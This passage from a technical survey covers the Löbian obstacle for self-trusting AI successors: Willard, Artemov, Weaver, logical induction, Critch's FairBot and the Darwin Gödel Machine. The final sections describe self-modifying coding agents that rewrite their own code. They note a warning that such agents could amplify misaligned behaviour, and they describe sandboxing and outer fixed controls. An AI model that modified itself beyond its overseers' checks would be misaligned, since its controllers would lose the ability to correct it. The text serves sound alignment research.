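Another approach leaves multiplication in place and restricts the consistency statement to small numbers. A *definable cut* is a definable set of numbers that the theory proves contains 0, the successor of each member, and every number smaller than a member. By Pudlák's results, nearly every theory with finitely many axioms has a cut for which it proves that no number in the cut codes a tableau proof of a contradiction. No consistent extension of Q has a cut for which it proves the same about ordinary proofs. PA proves by induction that every cut contains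 all numbers, so restricting the consistency statement to a cut doesn't weaken it.

### What Willard's theories can trust

Some of Willard's theories prove not only their own consistency but also a limited soundness schema, which he calls the *tangibility reflection principle*. Under this principle, if a sentence Ψ has a proof and x is not too large, then Ψ holds when every unbounded "for every number" in it covers only the numbers up to x. In one version, "not too large" means that there is a number v with x < v − 1. All ordinary numbers have this property, but the theory cannot prove that every number has it, because it cannot prove that there is always a larger number.

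The consequences for an agent whose successor uses the same theory are the reverse of those for PA. A Σ1 sentence such as "the button is eventually pressed" has no unbounded "for every" to restrict, so for each such sentence in Willard's language, the theory proves that the sentence is true if it has a proof. If A0 has a fixed, finite list of actions, A1 could carry out step 2 for the button goal one action at a time.

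The safety goal is a Π1 sentence: for every time t, the world is not destroyed before t. From a proof of this sentence in A0's theory, A1 can infer only that the world survives up to those times x for which A1 can prove that larger numbers exist. Willard shows that no better result is possible. By a version of Löb's theorem, no consistent theory that proves PA's Π1 theorems about subtraction and division can prove the unrestricted schema for all Π1 sentences.

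For any theory that contains PA, PA proves that if the theory is consistent, all its Π1 theorems are true. Willard's theories prove their own consistency but not the truth of their Π1 theorems, so they cannot prove this implication for themselves.

An agent that reasons in one of Willard's theories also cannot approve some very simple machines. Suppose a calculator must display the sum of any two numbers the user enters. To approve it, the agent has to prove that every two numbers have a sum, which is impossible in a theory without total addition. A theory without total multiplication has the same problem with a calculator that multiplies. Because of these gaps, Willard's theories cannot be used in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's construction, which uses a base theory that contains PA and needs a soundness schema with no limit on the size of numbers.

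Willard presents his theories as a partial answer to the puzzle of why people keep reasoning even though no reasonable conventional theory can prove its own consistency. Perhaps a thinker can at least assume that whatever he proves holds for numbers of reasonable size. An agent could make the same assumption, but it would have to accept that its safety guarantee might end at some unknown time.

### A separate proof for each derivation

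Artemov leaves PA and its definition of proof as they are, and identifies the consistency of PA with the separate instances of Con(PA), one for each number n. That PA proves every instance would not by itself amount to a consistency proof in PA, because PA also has to verify that it always succeeds. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, therefore defines a *selector proof* of a series F₀, F₁, F₂, … as a pair:

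- a primitive recursive function s, the *selector*, which computes from n a proof of Fₙ
- a single proof in PA, the *verifier*, that for every n, s(n) codes a PA-proof of Fₙ

He argues that mathematicians use such proofs all the time. For example, the usual proof that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial gives a method for computing the product's coefficients and proving the resulting equation in each case.

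Artemov's clearest example answers Moshe Vardi, who asked him in 2021 what is wrong with the following consistency proof. The combined theory has the axioms of every Pₙ, where P₀ is PA and each Pₙ₊₁ is Pₙ plus Con(Pₙ), as before. Any derivation in the combined theory uses finitely many axioms, so it is already a derivation in some Pₙ. Con(Pₙ) is an axiom of the combined theory, so the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. Artemov replies that nothing is wrong. The proof is a selector proof, and it does not conflict with Gödel's theorem because it does not prove the combined theory's consistency sentence.

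PA has no consistency axioms, but its reflexiveness, which Andrzej Mostowski proved in 1952, can be used instead. Artemov's selector takes a derivation D as input.

1. Find a number n that bounds the complexity of all the formulas in D, measured by how their quantifiers alternate.
2. Write down a formula Trₙ that defines truth for formulas of this complexity. PA has no definition of truth for all its formulas, but it has one for each such bound.
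3. Prove in PA that every axiom in D satisfies Trₙ and that the rules of inference preserve this property, so that every line of D satisfies it.
4. Prove in PA that 0 = 1 does not satisfy Trₙ. So 0 = 1 is not a line of D.

The construction is mechanical, and PA proves that it works for every D. *Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov, 2025) explains that Mostowski's theorem in its usual form would not be enough here. Its formal version states that for every n, *there is* a PA-proof that the first n axioms are consistent. Concluding from this that those axioms are consistent requires the implication □φ → φ, which PA does not prove in general. A selector instead supplies a particular proof for each ordinary n, and for a particular number m, PA does prove "if m codes a proof of φ, then φ".

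### Which consistency proofs Gödel's theorem excludes

*Non-Compact Proofs* calls a selector proof *compact* if all the proofs s(0), s(1), s(2), … use axioms from one finite set. For any such set, PA can prove the full soundness schema. So if a series F(0), F(1), F(2), … has a compact selector proof, PA also proves the single sentence "for every n, F(n)". Artemov credits this observation to Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025). Gödel's theorem therefore excludes exactly the compact proofs of PA's consistency. Artemov's proof is not compact, because it needs stronger induction axioms as the formulas in D become more complex.

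The same distinction applies to agents. A1 can use PA to certify an A0 restricted to a fixed finite set of PA's axioms, but not an A0 that has all of PA. The restricted A0 is weaker than A1, so this is another finite descent.

Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noticed independently in 2019 that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). A contradiction in that theory amounts to a PA-proof of □(0 = 1), so a selector proof would require PA to prove that for every x, PA proves "x does not code a proof of □(0 = 1)". PA also proves that if some x does code such a proof, then PA proves that it does. With the selector proof, PA would therefore prove that if □(0 = 1) has a proof, PA is inconsistent. This is □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1), so by Löb's theorem PA would prove □(0 = 1), which is false. Selector proofs of consistency do exist for some weaker extensions of PA. Gadsby finds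 infinitely many such extensions that are sound, with a caveat about whether all these proofs meet Artemov's informal standard.

That informal standard is the weakest point of the programme. A selector could first check whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the selector outputs the routine verification. If it does, the selector uses the resulting contradiction to derive that n codes no such proof. PA easily proves that this selector always outputs a proof of the right sentence, but the argument gives no reason to think PA is consistent. Artemov agrees and calls the second kind of output a fake proof. In his view, a consistency proof must first be a convincing informal argument, and the formal version only certifies that the argument uses nothing beyond PA. He adds that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also needs an informal judgement, since only such a judgement rules out Rosser's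 provable sentence as an expression of consistency.

The reply is fair about mathematicians, but an agent that acts only on formal proofs has no informal argument to add, and the formal result alone gives it little assurance. Artemov extends his construction to every theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, including W, which is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". So W has a selector proof of its own consistency and also proves that some number codes a contradiction in W.

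Artemov also claims that his result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI, but it does not remove the Löbian obstacle. As he emphasises, selector proofs add no new theorems to PA, so an agent whose rule requires a PA-proof of its goal gains no new abilities. A1 could already carry out step 2 for each particular proof, but it still lacks the general statement.

### Accepting a proof that there is a proof

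One could relax the agent's rule instead. Let the goal be that H(t) holds for every time t, and let the relaxed rule accept a proof of

for every t, □_PA H(t)

in place of a proof of "for every t, H(t)". Since PA is sound, the relaxed rule never leads to a false conclusion.

Suppose A0 uses PA with the original rule and takes some action b. Then PA proves that if A0 takes b, H(t) holds for every t. PA also proves that A0 takes b, because a finite computation settles this. So PA proves H(t) for each t. A1 can carry out this reasoning in PA, and the relaxed rule then allows it to build A0.

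But A0 does not have the relaxed rule. If it did, A1 could prove only that □□H(t) holds for every t. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □□φ → □φ only if it already proves □φ, so A1 has no general way to remove the extra box. Each generation needs a rule that accepts one more box than its successor's, so the sequence ends after finitely many generations, as it does with the theories T+2, T+1 and T.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) adapts several problems of this kind from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In one, a machine builds an assistant that only proves theorems. The assistant reports that it has proved A, a sentence that would permit some action. The machine knows exactly how the assistant reasons, but it must still check the proof line by line before acting, because it cannot infer A from "A has a proof". In another, the machine proves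 "A, or A has a proof". Either alternative ought to permit the action, but the machine can derive neither.

Weaver adds to the theory a predicate for a sentence being *assertible*, meaning that it has a perfect rational justification. As φ means "φ is assertible". The main axiom schema, capture, is φ → As φ. The reverse implication, As φ → φ, is not an axiom, because accepting it would mean accepting all justifications as sound at once, including those that rely on it. The other axioms let As distribute over the logical connectives. For example, "for every n, φ(n)" is assertible if and only if each φ(n) is. The logic is intuitionistic, so when a sentence contains As, one may not assume that either it or its negation holds.

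These restrictions prevent the liar paradox from producing a contradiction. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, it is assertible by capture but also not assertible by definition, so L is false. If we also had the axiom As L → L, we could infer that L is not assertible. This is what L states, so we would have a contradiction. Without that axiom, the argument stops at "L is false".

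A further axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible. The theory can then prove, by induction on the lines of a proof, that each of its own theorems is assertible. It also proves that its consistency is assertible. For every g, the theory proves that "g does not code a contradiction" has a proof, by the trivial argument behind the fake selector. Each of these statements is therefore assertible, and so is the general statement that no g codes a contradiction.

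The theory still cannot prove Con, by Gödel's theorem. Weaver proves that if the underlying axioms of arithmetic are true, the theory never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, however many times it applies As. The assumption is necessary because the theory proves As(0 = 1) when it is built on W.

To use assertibility, Weaver gives the machine a new rule: if A permits an action, so does As A. The machine can now act on its assistant's report, because "A has a proof" implies As A. The rule also solves the second problem, since A and "A has a proof" both imply As A.

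### Delegating actions

The new rule does not solve the problem of a successor that acts on its own. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to avoid the problem by letting the successor prove theorems but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this might mean allowing it to rewrite only certain parts of its code.

His other proposal lets the successor act and counts the applications of As. He adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. Agent i may act after proving that its action makes G assertible to depth κᵢ, meaning with κᵢ applications of As in front of G. If the second agent acts, the first can infer that G is assertible to depth κ₂ and that this fact is itself assertible. G is then assertible to depth κ₂ + 1 = κ₁, so the first agent may build the second. Every later agent can repeat the argument in the same theory.

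The number of applications still falls by one in each generation. An endless sequence of natural numbers cannot keep decreasing, so no natural numbers satisfy all the equations, and the κ's have values only in nonstandard models. Any single proof uses only finitely many of the equations, so one can read κ₁ in that proof as some very large natural number. Weaver calls the system nonstandard and doubts that the problem in its present form has a standard solution. The agents also conclude only that G is assertible to some depth, so their designers have to supply the step from there to the truth of G.

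In *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) combines an assertibility predicate with a truth predicate that applies to sentences containing that same truth predicate, and proves the system consistent. The system needs a third predicate, for meaningfulness, because sentences about their own truth do not always have a clear meaning.

### Theories that state their own truth

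A theory can contain the schema "if this theory proves φ, then φ" and have only true theorems, as long as it cannot identify its own program. In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander (2020) studies theories whose language has a primitive operator K, where Kφ means "this theory proves φ". Because K is not defined in terms of Gödel numbers, Löb's theorem does not apply directly to the schema Kφ → φ.

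Löb's theorem does apply if the theory also has axioms stating that a particular program e lists exactly its theorems. Kφ is then equivalent to "program e outputs φ", which is an ordinary Σ1 statement about a computation. The schema becomes "if program e outputs φ, then φ", and given the usual background axioms about provability, Löb's theorem lets the theory prove every φ. Alexander states the general result that a theory is untrue if it expresses both its own truth and a specific program for itself and includes some mild further axioms.

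William Reinhardt conjectured, and Timothy Carlson proved, that a true theory can state its own truth and also state that some program lists its theorems, without specifying which program. Alexander showed that a true theory can name its exact program if it does not also state its own truth.

His 2020 paper extends both results to families of theories that refer to one another. He arranges the theories in an order with no infinite descending chain. In one family, every theory names the exact program of every theory, including itself, and states that all the theories below it are true. He proves these theories true by working upward through the order, so that each theory states the truth only of theories already proved true. In another family, each theory also states that it is itself true, but it names the exact programs only of the theories below it.

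A parent that builds a successor has to write a particular program, so it must know both the program's code and that what the program proves is true. Alexander's first family provides both only for theories further down the order, and a line of successors that always moves down must end. In the second family, A1 can state that whatever its own theory proves is true, but it cannot prove from the source code of an exact copy of itself that the copy uses this theory. A1's trust in itself therefore does not extend to the copy. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, leaving one's code unchanged is also a choice of successor, so A1 could not use this trust to justify even staying as it is.

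Alexander shows by an indirect argument that families of both kinds also exist for some orders that contain an infinite descending sequence, provided that the theories have no extra vocabulary for computable ordinals. If the theories contain PA, no algorithm can find an infinite descending sequence in such an order. Such an algorithm would produce a list of theories that each prove the next one sound, and by the procrastination theorem these theories, which are supposed to be true, would have false theorems. Deterministic agents in a computable world that build one successor after another would be such an algorithm.

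## Trusting a successor without a consistency proof

A parent doesn't need a general proof about its successor's theory if it accepts a weaker guarantee. It might require only that the successor be no worse than itself, or that the successor's conclusions be true with high probability. Some recent self-modifying systems rely on tests instead of proofs.

### No worse than the parent

The 2017 post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reduces the problem to a small game. Someone asks a program X either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y, whose source code it can read, as its successor. X is a *winner* if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on. X may consult an oracle that reports whether PA proves a given sentence, so running time doesn't matter.

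A program that accepts chocolate and rejects every successor is a winner. A program that accepts only exact copies of itself as successors is also a winner, but it would reject a copy that differed by a single comment in the code. A program that accepts Y whenever PA proves that Y is a winner is more flexible, but the Löbian obstacle prevents it from accepting itself.

Suppose instead that X accepts Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X then accepts itself, because "if X is a winner, then X is a winner" is trivial. Unfortunately, it also accepts every other program. Let A be the sentence "X accepts Y".

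1. A winner accepts only winners, by definition. So PA proves that if A is true, then Y is a winner if X is.
2. By D1 and D2, PA proves that if A has a proof, so does "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner".
3. By X's rule, A is true if that sentence has a proof. So PA proves □A → A.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A. PA is sound, so X accepts Y, even if Y refuses chocolate.

The post's solution is to count steps. A program loses in one step if it says no to chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that says no, and so on. X now says yes to chocolate and accepts Y exactly if PA proves

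for every n, if X cannot lose within n steps, then Y cannot lose within n steps.

The argument that made X accept everything no longer works. From "X accepts Y", PA can prove only that if X cannot lose within n + 1 steps, then Y cannot lose within n, which is one step less than the condition requires. Here is the proof that X is a winner.

1. X says yes to chocolate, so it cannot lose within one step.
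2. Suppose X accepts Y. Then PA proves the condition, and since PA is sound, the condition is true. For n = 1, it implies that Y cannot lose within one step.
3. This holds for every program that X accepts, so X cannot lose within two steps.
4. By the condition for n = 2, Y cannot lose within two steps either, so X cannot lose within three, and so on.

X accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. It also accepts its own code, for which the condition is again trivial. But step 2 uses the soundness of PA, which PA does not prove. X never proves that it is a winner, though the programmer who wrote X believes that it is, because they trust PA.

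This outside belief has to be true, not just consistent. Suppose the rule used W, the theory PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". Let D be a program that refuses chocolate, and let Y say yes to chocolate but accept D. W proves that every sentence has a proof in W, so it proves that X accepts D and that X therefore loses within two steps. The condition for Y then holds trivially in W for every n above 1, and it holds for n = 1 because Y says yes to chocolate. So X accepts Y, and Y accepts D.

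The rule also does not let successors use a stronger theory. Let X′ be the same program with ZFC in place of PA. If ZFC were inconsistent, X′ would accept D, so PA proves that if X′ is safe for two steps, then ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves that PA is sound, and therefore that X is a winner. So if PA proved the condition for X′, ZFC would prove Con(ZFC). Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, X does not accept X′.

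In a variant the post credits to Wei, X accepts Y if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X accepts. X would then accept every later program, again provided that PA is sound. The post leaves open how its own rule relates to parametric polymorphism, which also counts steps. One difference is that the player using PA(κ) proves its own safety for κ steps, whereas X proves nothing about its own safety.

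Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, returns to the chocolate problem and proposes proving that safety proofs will exist instead of proving safety directly. He points out that the idea is old. As with the rule that accepts a proof that there is a proof, someone who trusts the theory must still take the last step, from the existence of a safety proof to safety.

### Knowing one's own probabilities to within any margin

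Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent theory containing arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem.

Their system assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, and its language has a symbol for P, so the sentences can be about the system's own probabilities. The *reflection principle* reads as follows, for all fractions a and b:

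if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does. The converse holds in a slightly weaker form. If the system gives any positive probability to "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b", then P(φ) is between a and b, inclusive.

Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* illustrates the principle with a sentence G that amounts to "you assign this sentence a probability below 30%".

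- If P(G) were below 0.3, the system would be certain of that. It would therefore be certain of G, and P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were above 0.3, the system would be certain that G is false, and P(G) would be 0.

So P(G) is exactly 0.3. The system is certain that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it cannot be certain that P(G) is exactly 0.3, because it would then be certain that G is false. It assigns 30% probability to P(G) being slightly below 0.3 and 70% to P(G) being at least 0.3. In the discussion of the post, Christiano compares this to programming with decimal numbers, where programmers never rely on two numbers being exactly equal.

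A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such probabilities exist, but its proof gives no way to compute them. Yudkowsky therefore did not regard the Löbian obstacle as solved. A solution would require a computable version of the system and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. The system is also subject to the procrastination paradox.

Comments on the post describe a problem with decision-making. Let G now be the sentence "P(G) is below 0.1", so that P(G) is 0.1. Action A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, and action B always pays 5. A pays 9 on average, so the agent should choose A. But suppose the agent is certain that it will choose B. The reflection principle doesn't restrict its beliefs about what would be true if it chose A, so it may consider G likely in that case. Then A looks worse than B, so the agent chooses B, and its certainty is correct.

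### Expecting consistency before checking it

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm, runnable in principle, that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day while a slow process lists the theorems of a base theory such as PA. It treats the probability of a sentence φ as the price of a share that pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 0.7 is a price of 70 cents. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of daily prices against which no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The algorithm simulates such traders and sets each day's prices so that their combined trades would make almost no profit.

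Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and consider the sentence "no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability a logical inductor assigns to this sentence on day n approaches 1 as n increases. If PA is consistent, it proves each of these sentences by a finite search, so a share in any of them, priced at the sentence's probability, eventually pays a dollar. If the prices kept falling well below a dollar, a trader could profit without limit by repeatedly buying a share and waiting for it to pay. The price must therefore be close to a dollar on day n when n is large, even if the search takes far longer than n days.

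The same holds for any consistent theory whose axioms an algorithm can list. A logical inductor based on PA therefore comes to assign a high probability to ZFC having no short contradiction, even though PA cannot prove ZFC consistent. An algorithm that treated every theory as consistent until a contradiction was found would do this too, but a logical inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent theories. Given an efficiently generated list of them, for large n it assigns a probability close to 1 by day n that the nth theory is inconsistent, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to find by then.

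These sentences are closely related to the condition ψ(n) in the endless chains. In the toy code, a proof with k symbols has a Gödel number with k digits, so "no contradiction in ZF has k or fewer symbols" means that ψ(n) holds for every n below 10ᵏ. A logical inductor therefore learns to assign high probability to these conditions before anyone checks them.

A logical inductor does not become certain of the general statement Con(ZF). Garrabrant and colleagues show that a sentence the base theory neither proves nor refutes keeps a probability strictly between 0 and 1, even in the limit. A trader could spend 50 cents on shares in the sentence when their price, which is the sentence's probability, falls below 50 cents, another 25 cents when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. Each purchase buys at least one share, and the total cost never exceeds a dollar. If the price fell towards 0, the trader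 would own more and more shares in a sentence that might still be true, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out. The same argument for the negation keeps the price away from 1. The limiting probability of Con(PA) need not be high.

The table compares the two ways of reasoning, assuming that ZF is consistent.

| Sentence | PA | Logical inductor based on PA |
|---|---|---|
| No contradiction in ZF has f(n) or fewer symbols | proves it after a finite search | probability near 1 on day n, for large n |
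| Con(ZF) | does not prove it | probability stays strictly between 0 and 1 |
| If the reasoner comes to accept φ, then φ | proves it only if it proves φ | holds approximately, as a statement about probabilities |

The last row concerns self-trust. Roughly speaking, a logical inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its later probability for φ being above p, is at least about p. This is a counterpart of □φ → φ, but it does not lead to the conclusion of Löb's theorem. The precise version has to replace the sharp condition "above p" with a gradual one because of sentences like G. Let φ be the sentence "the inductor's later probability for φ will be below 0.5". If that later probability is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so the inductor's current probability for φ conditional on this should be about 0. Conditional only on the later probability being extremely close to 0.5, the inductor assigns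 φ a probability of about 0.5.

If the successor's goal is that the world survive until a fixed time t, the parent agent only needs to rule out contradictions in S up to some length, provided that length is enough to cover the computation of the world up to t. If the goal is that the world is never destroyed, no finite length is enough, and the parent's remaining doubt about Con(S) carries over to its conclusion.

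The theorems also don't establish when the probabilities become reliable. A logical inductor would still qualify as one if all its prices on day 23 were replaced with nonsense, so an agent has no guarantee that the probabilities will be reliable on the day it must decide about a successor. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, and it makes no decisions.

### Demski's case for probabilistic results

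Abram Demski, first author of *Understanding Trust*, has lost interest in the Löbian approach. He expects that probabilistic results can be strong enough and that their solutions will look less suspicious than those designed to get around Löb's theorem. He also thinks an agent is better described as maximising expected value than as acting only on proofs. He wants proofs that the system as a whole has certain safety properties and that its successors keep them, rather than an agent that proves each action safe. Such proofs should rest on assumptions that are as reasonable as possible, and researchers should also check what happens when those assumptions are slightly wrong.

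Demski still thinks that reasoning like Löb's may matter for cooperation between agents, but he hopes to replace Löb's theorem there with *Payor's lemma*. The lemma, which has a short proof, states that if T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x.

1. T proves x → (□x → x), by logic alone. By D1 and D2, T proves □x → □(□x → x).
2. Together with the hypothesis, this gives □x → x.
3. By D1, T proves □(□x → x). By the hypothesis again, T proves x.

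Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this needs neither a self-referential sentence nor D3.

In spring 2025, Demski ran a research project with four mentees, including Norman Hsia, a co-author of *Understanding Trust*. The paper's theorem about agents that choose all their responses in one computation concerns expected utility rather than provability. Demski has since written about condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts. He describes the important results on trust between agents as something the research may still produce.

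### Does the obstacle affect real systems?

Some critics with experience in program verification doubt that a real system would meet this obstacle. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, but engineers routinely verify programs they have written to be easy to verify. An AI could likewise design its modifications to be easy to verify. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, list every possible transition between them, and check a proposed decision procedure against this list.

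Defenders of the research reply that this works for a successor whose design the parent can examine in detail. They are concerned with the millionth version of a system, which the version before it will design using principles that nobody yet understands. The first version can only argue that each version will approve a successor only if it is safe, and Löb's theorem obstructs this kind of argument. The critics also asked for a concrete system that runs into the problem, but the defenders could offer only toy models because nobody could write down a general AI of the relevant kind.

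*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* disputes the problem itself, arguing that soundness depends on what an agent's symbols refer to, which no logic can determine on its own. A chess program without the rule for castling will draw false conclusions about some games, however good its logic is. Every agent therefore has to start with a belief, outside its logic L, that its reasoning in L is sound, and revise that belief if experience contradicts it. An agent with this belief will also accept a proof in L from any other agent, so the post concludes that the obstacle disappears.

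A commenter replies that adding the new belief to L gives a stronger system, L′, which implies that L is sound but not that L′ is. The agent can rely on others that use L, but not on others that share its belief about L and act on it. This repeats the step from T to T+1. The author answers that the parent needs to trust only its successor's proofs in L, so it does not matter whether the successor believes L to be sound. That is right for a successor that only carries out a task, but one that builds another agent must itself believe L to be sound, and its parent then has to trust conclusions that cannot be proved in L. The commenter also complains that the post never describes an agent that reasons differently from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's, and the author confirms that the agent's reasoning is the same.

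Perhaps the obstacle is an artefact of unlimited computing power, since Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that limits on length do not remove it. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof with at most k characters". Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Critch proves that

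if T ⊢ for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then T ⊢ p(k) for every k above some bound.

The proof follows Löb's while keeping track of proof lengths. Joining two proofs, as in D2, adds a constant number of characters, and writing the number k takes about log k characters. The bounded form of D3 may add more, because it turns a proof into a proof that the first one exists. Critch estimates that in a well-designed theorem prover this increase is only proportional to the original length. In that case f only has to grow faster than log k.

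Critch's main example is FairBot, a program that plays a two-player game. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The players can read each other's code, and FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, within a limit of about k characters, that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet and k is large, both find a proof and cooperate. To see why, let p(k) be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". A proof of p(k) within the limit makes FairBot cooperate, so T proves the hypothesis of the bounded theorem, and p(k) follows. The result is surprising because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, which suggests that both searches would fail. Critch reports that everyone he asked, dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, got the answer wrong at first or gave an invalid argument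 for it.

Critch's theorem is an obstacle for an agent building successors. If a parent has a single argument for trusting copies of itself with any proof limit k, then for all large k it can prove that every action achieves the goal. For one particular limit, it could check every proof that fits, but it wanted to leave that work to the successor. The theorem therefore answers the objection that real systems have finite resources, but not the objection that they may never justify their modifications by proof.

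### Tests in place of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a self-modifying system that, unlike the Gödel machine, does not have to prove that a change is an improvement before making it. They consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes. For instance, giving a coding program a tool for running tests may help or confuse it, depending on the language model it uses.

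The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one *coding agent*, a program that uses a language model to edit code. In each round, a fixed outer program selects an agent from an archive, favouring high scores and few descendants. The selected agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The outer program then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even when it scores lower than its parent.

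After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks used from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, while the first agent solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two comparison runs did worse, one in which the original agent made all the modifications and one that kept only the latest version. The improvements also carried over when the agents used another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first agent scored 19.0% with it, and the best scored 59.5%.

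Such tests measure even programming ability imperfectly. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full set. Zhang and colleagues also assume that agents with better programming scores are better at modifying themselves. They warn that if the tests omit properties such as safety, the process could amplify misaligned behaviour from one generation to the next. They ran all agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change. An earlier version can be restored from the archive, but only after someone notices a problem.

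The Löbian obstacle does not arise here because no agent has to justify its successor. The outer program selects and tests the agents, and they cannot modify it or the language model. Later systems differ in what they leave fixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

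Some alignment researchers would prefer to assume a fixed outer level and study how to make the system inside it safe, which might avoid the obstacle. Demski is more pessimistic, arguing that if nobody understands the algorithm a system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views on self-improvement.
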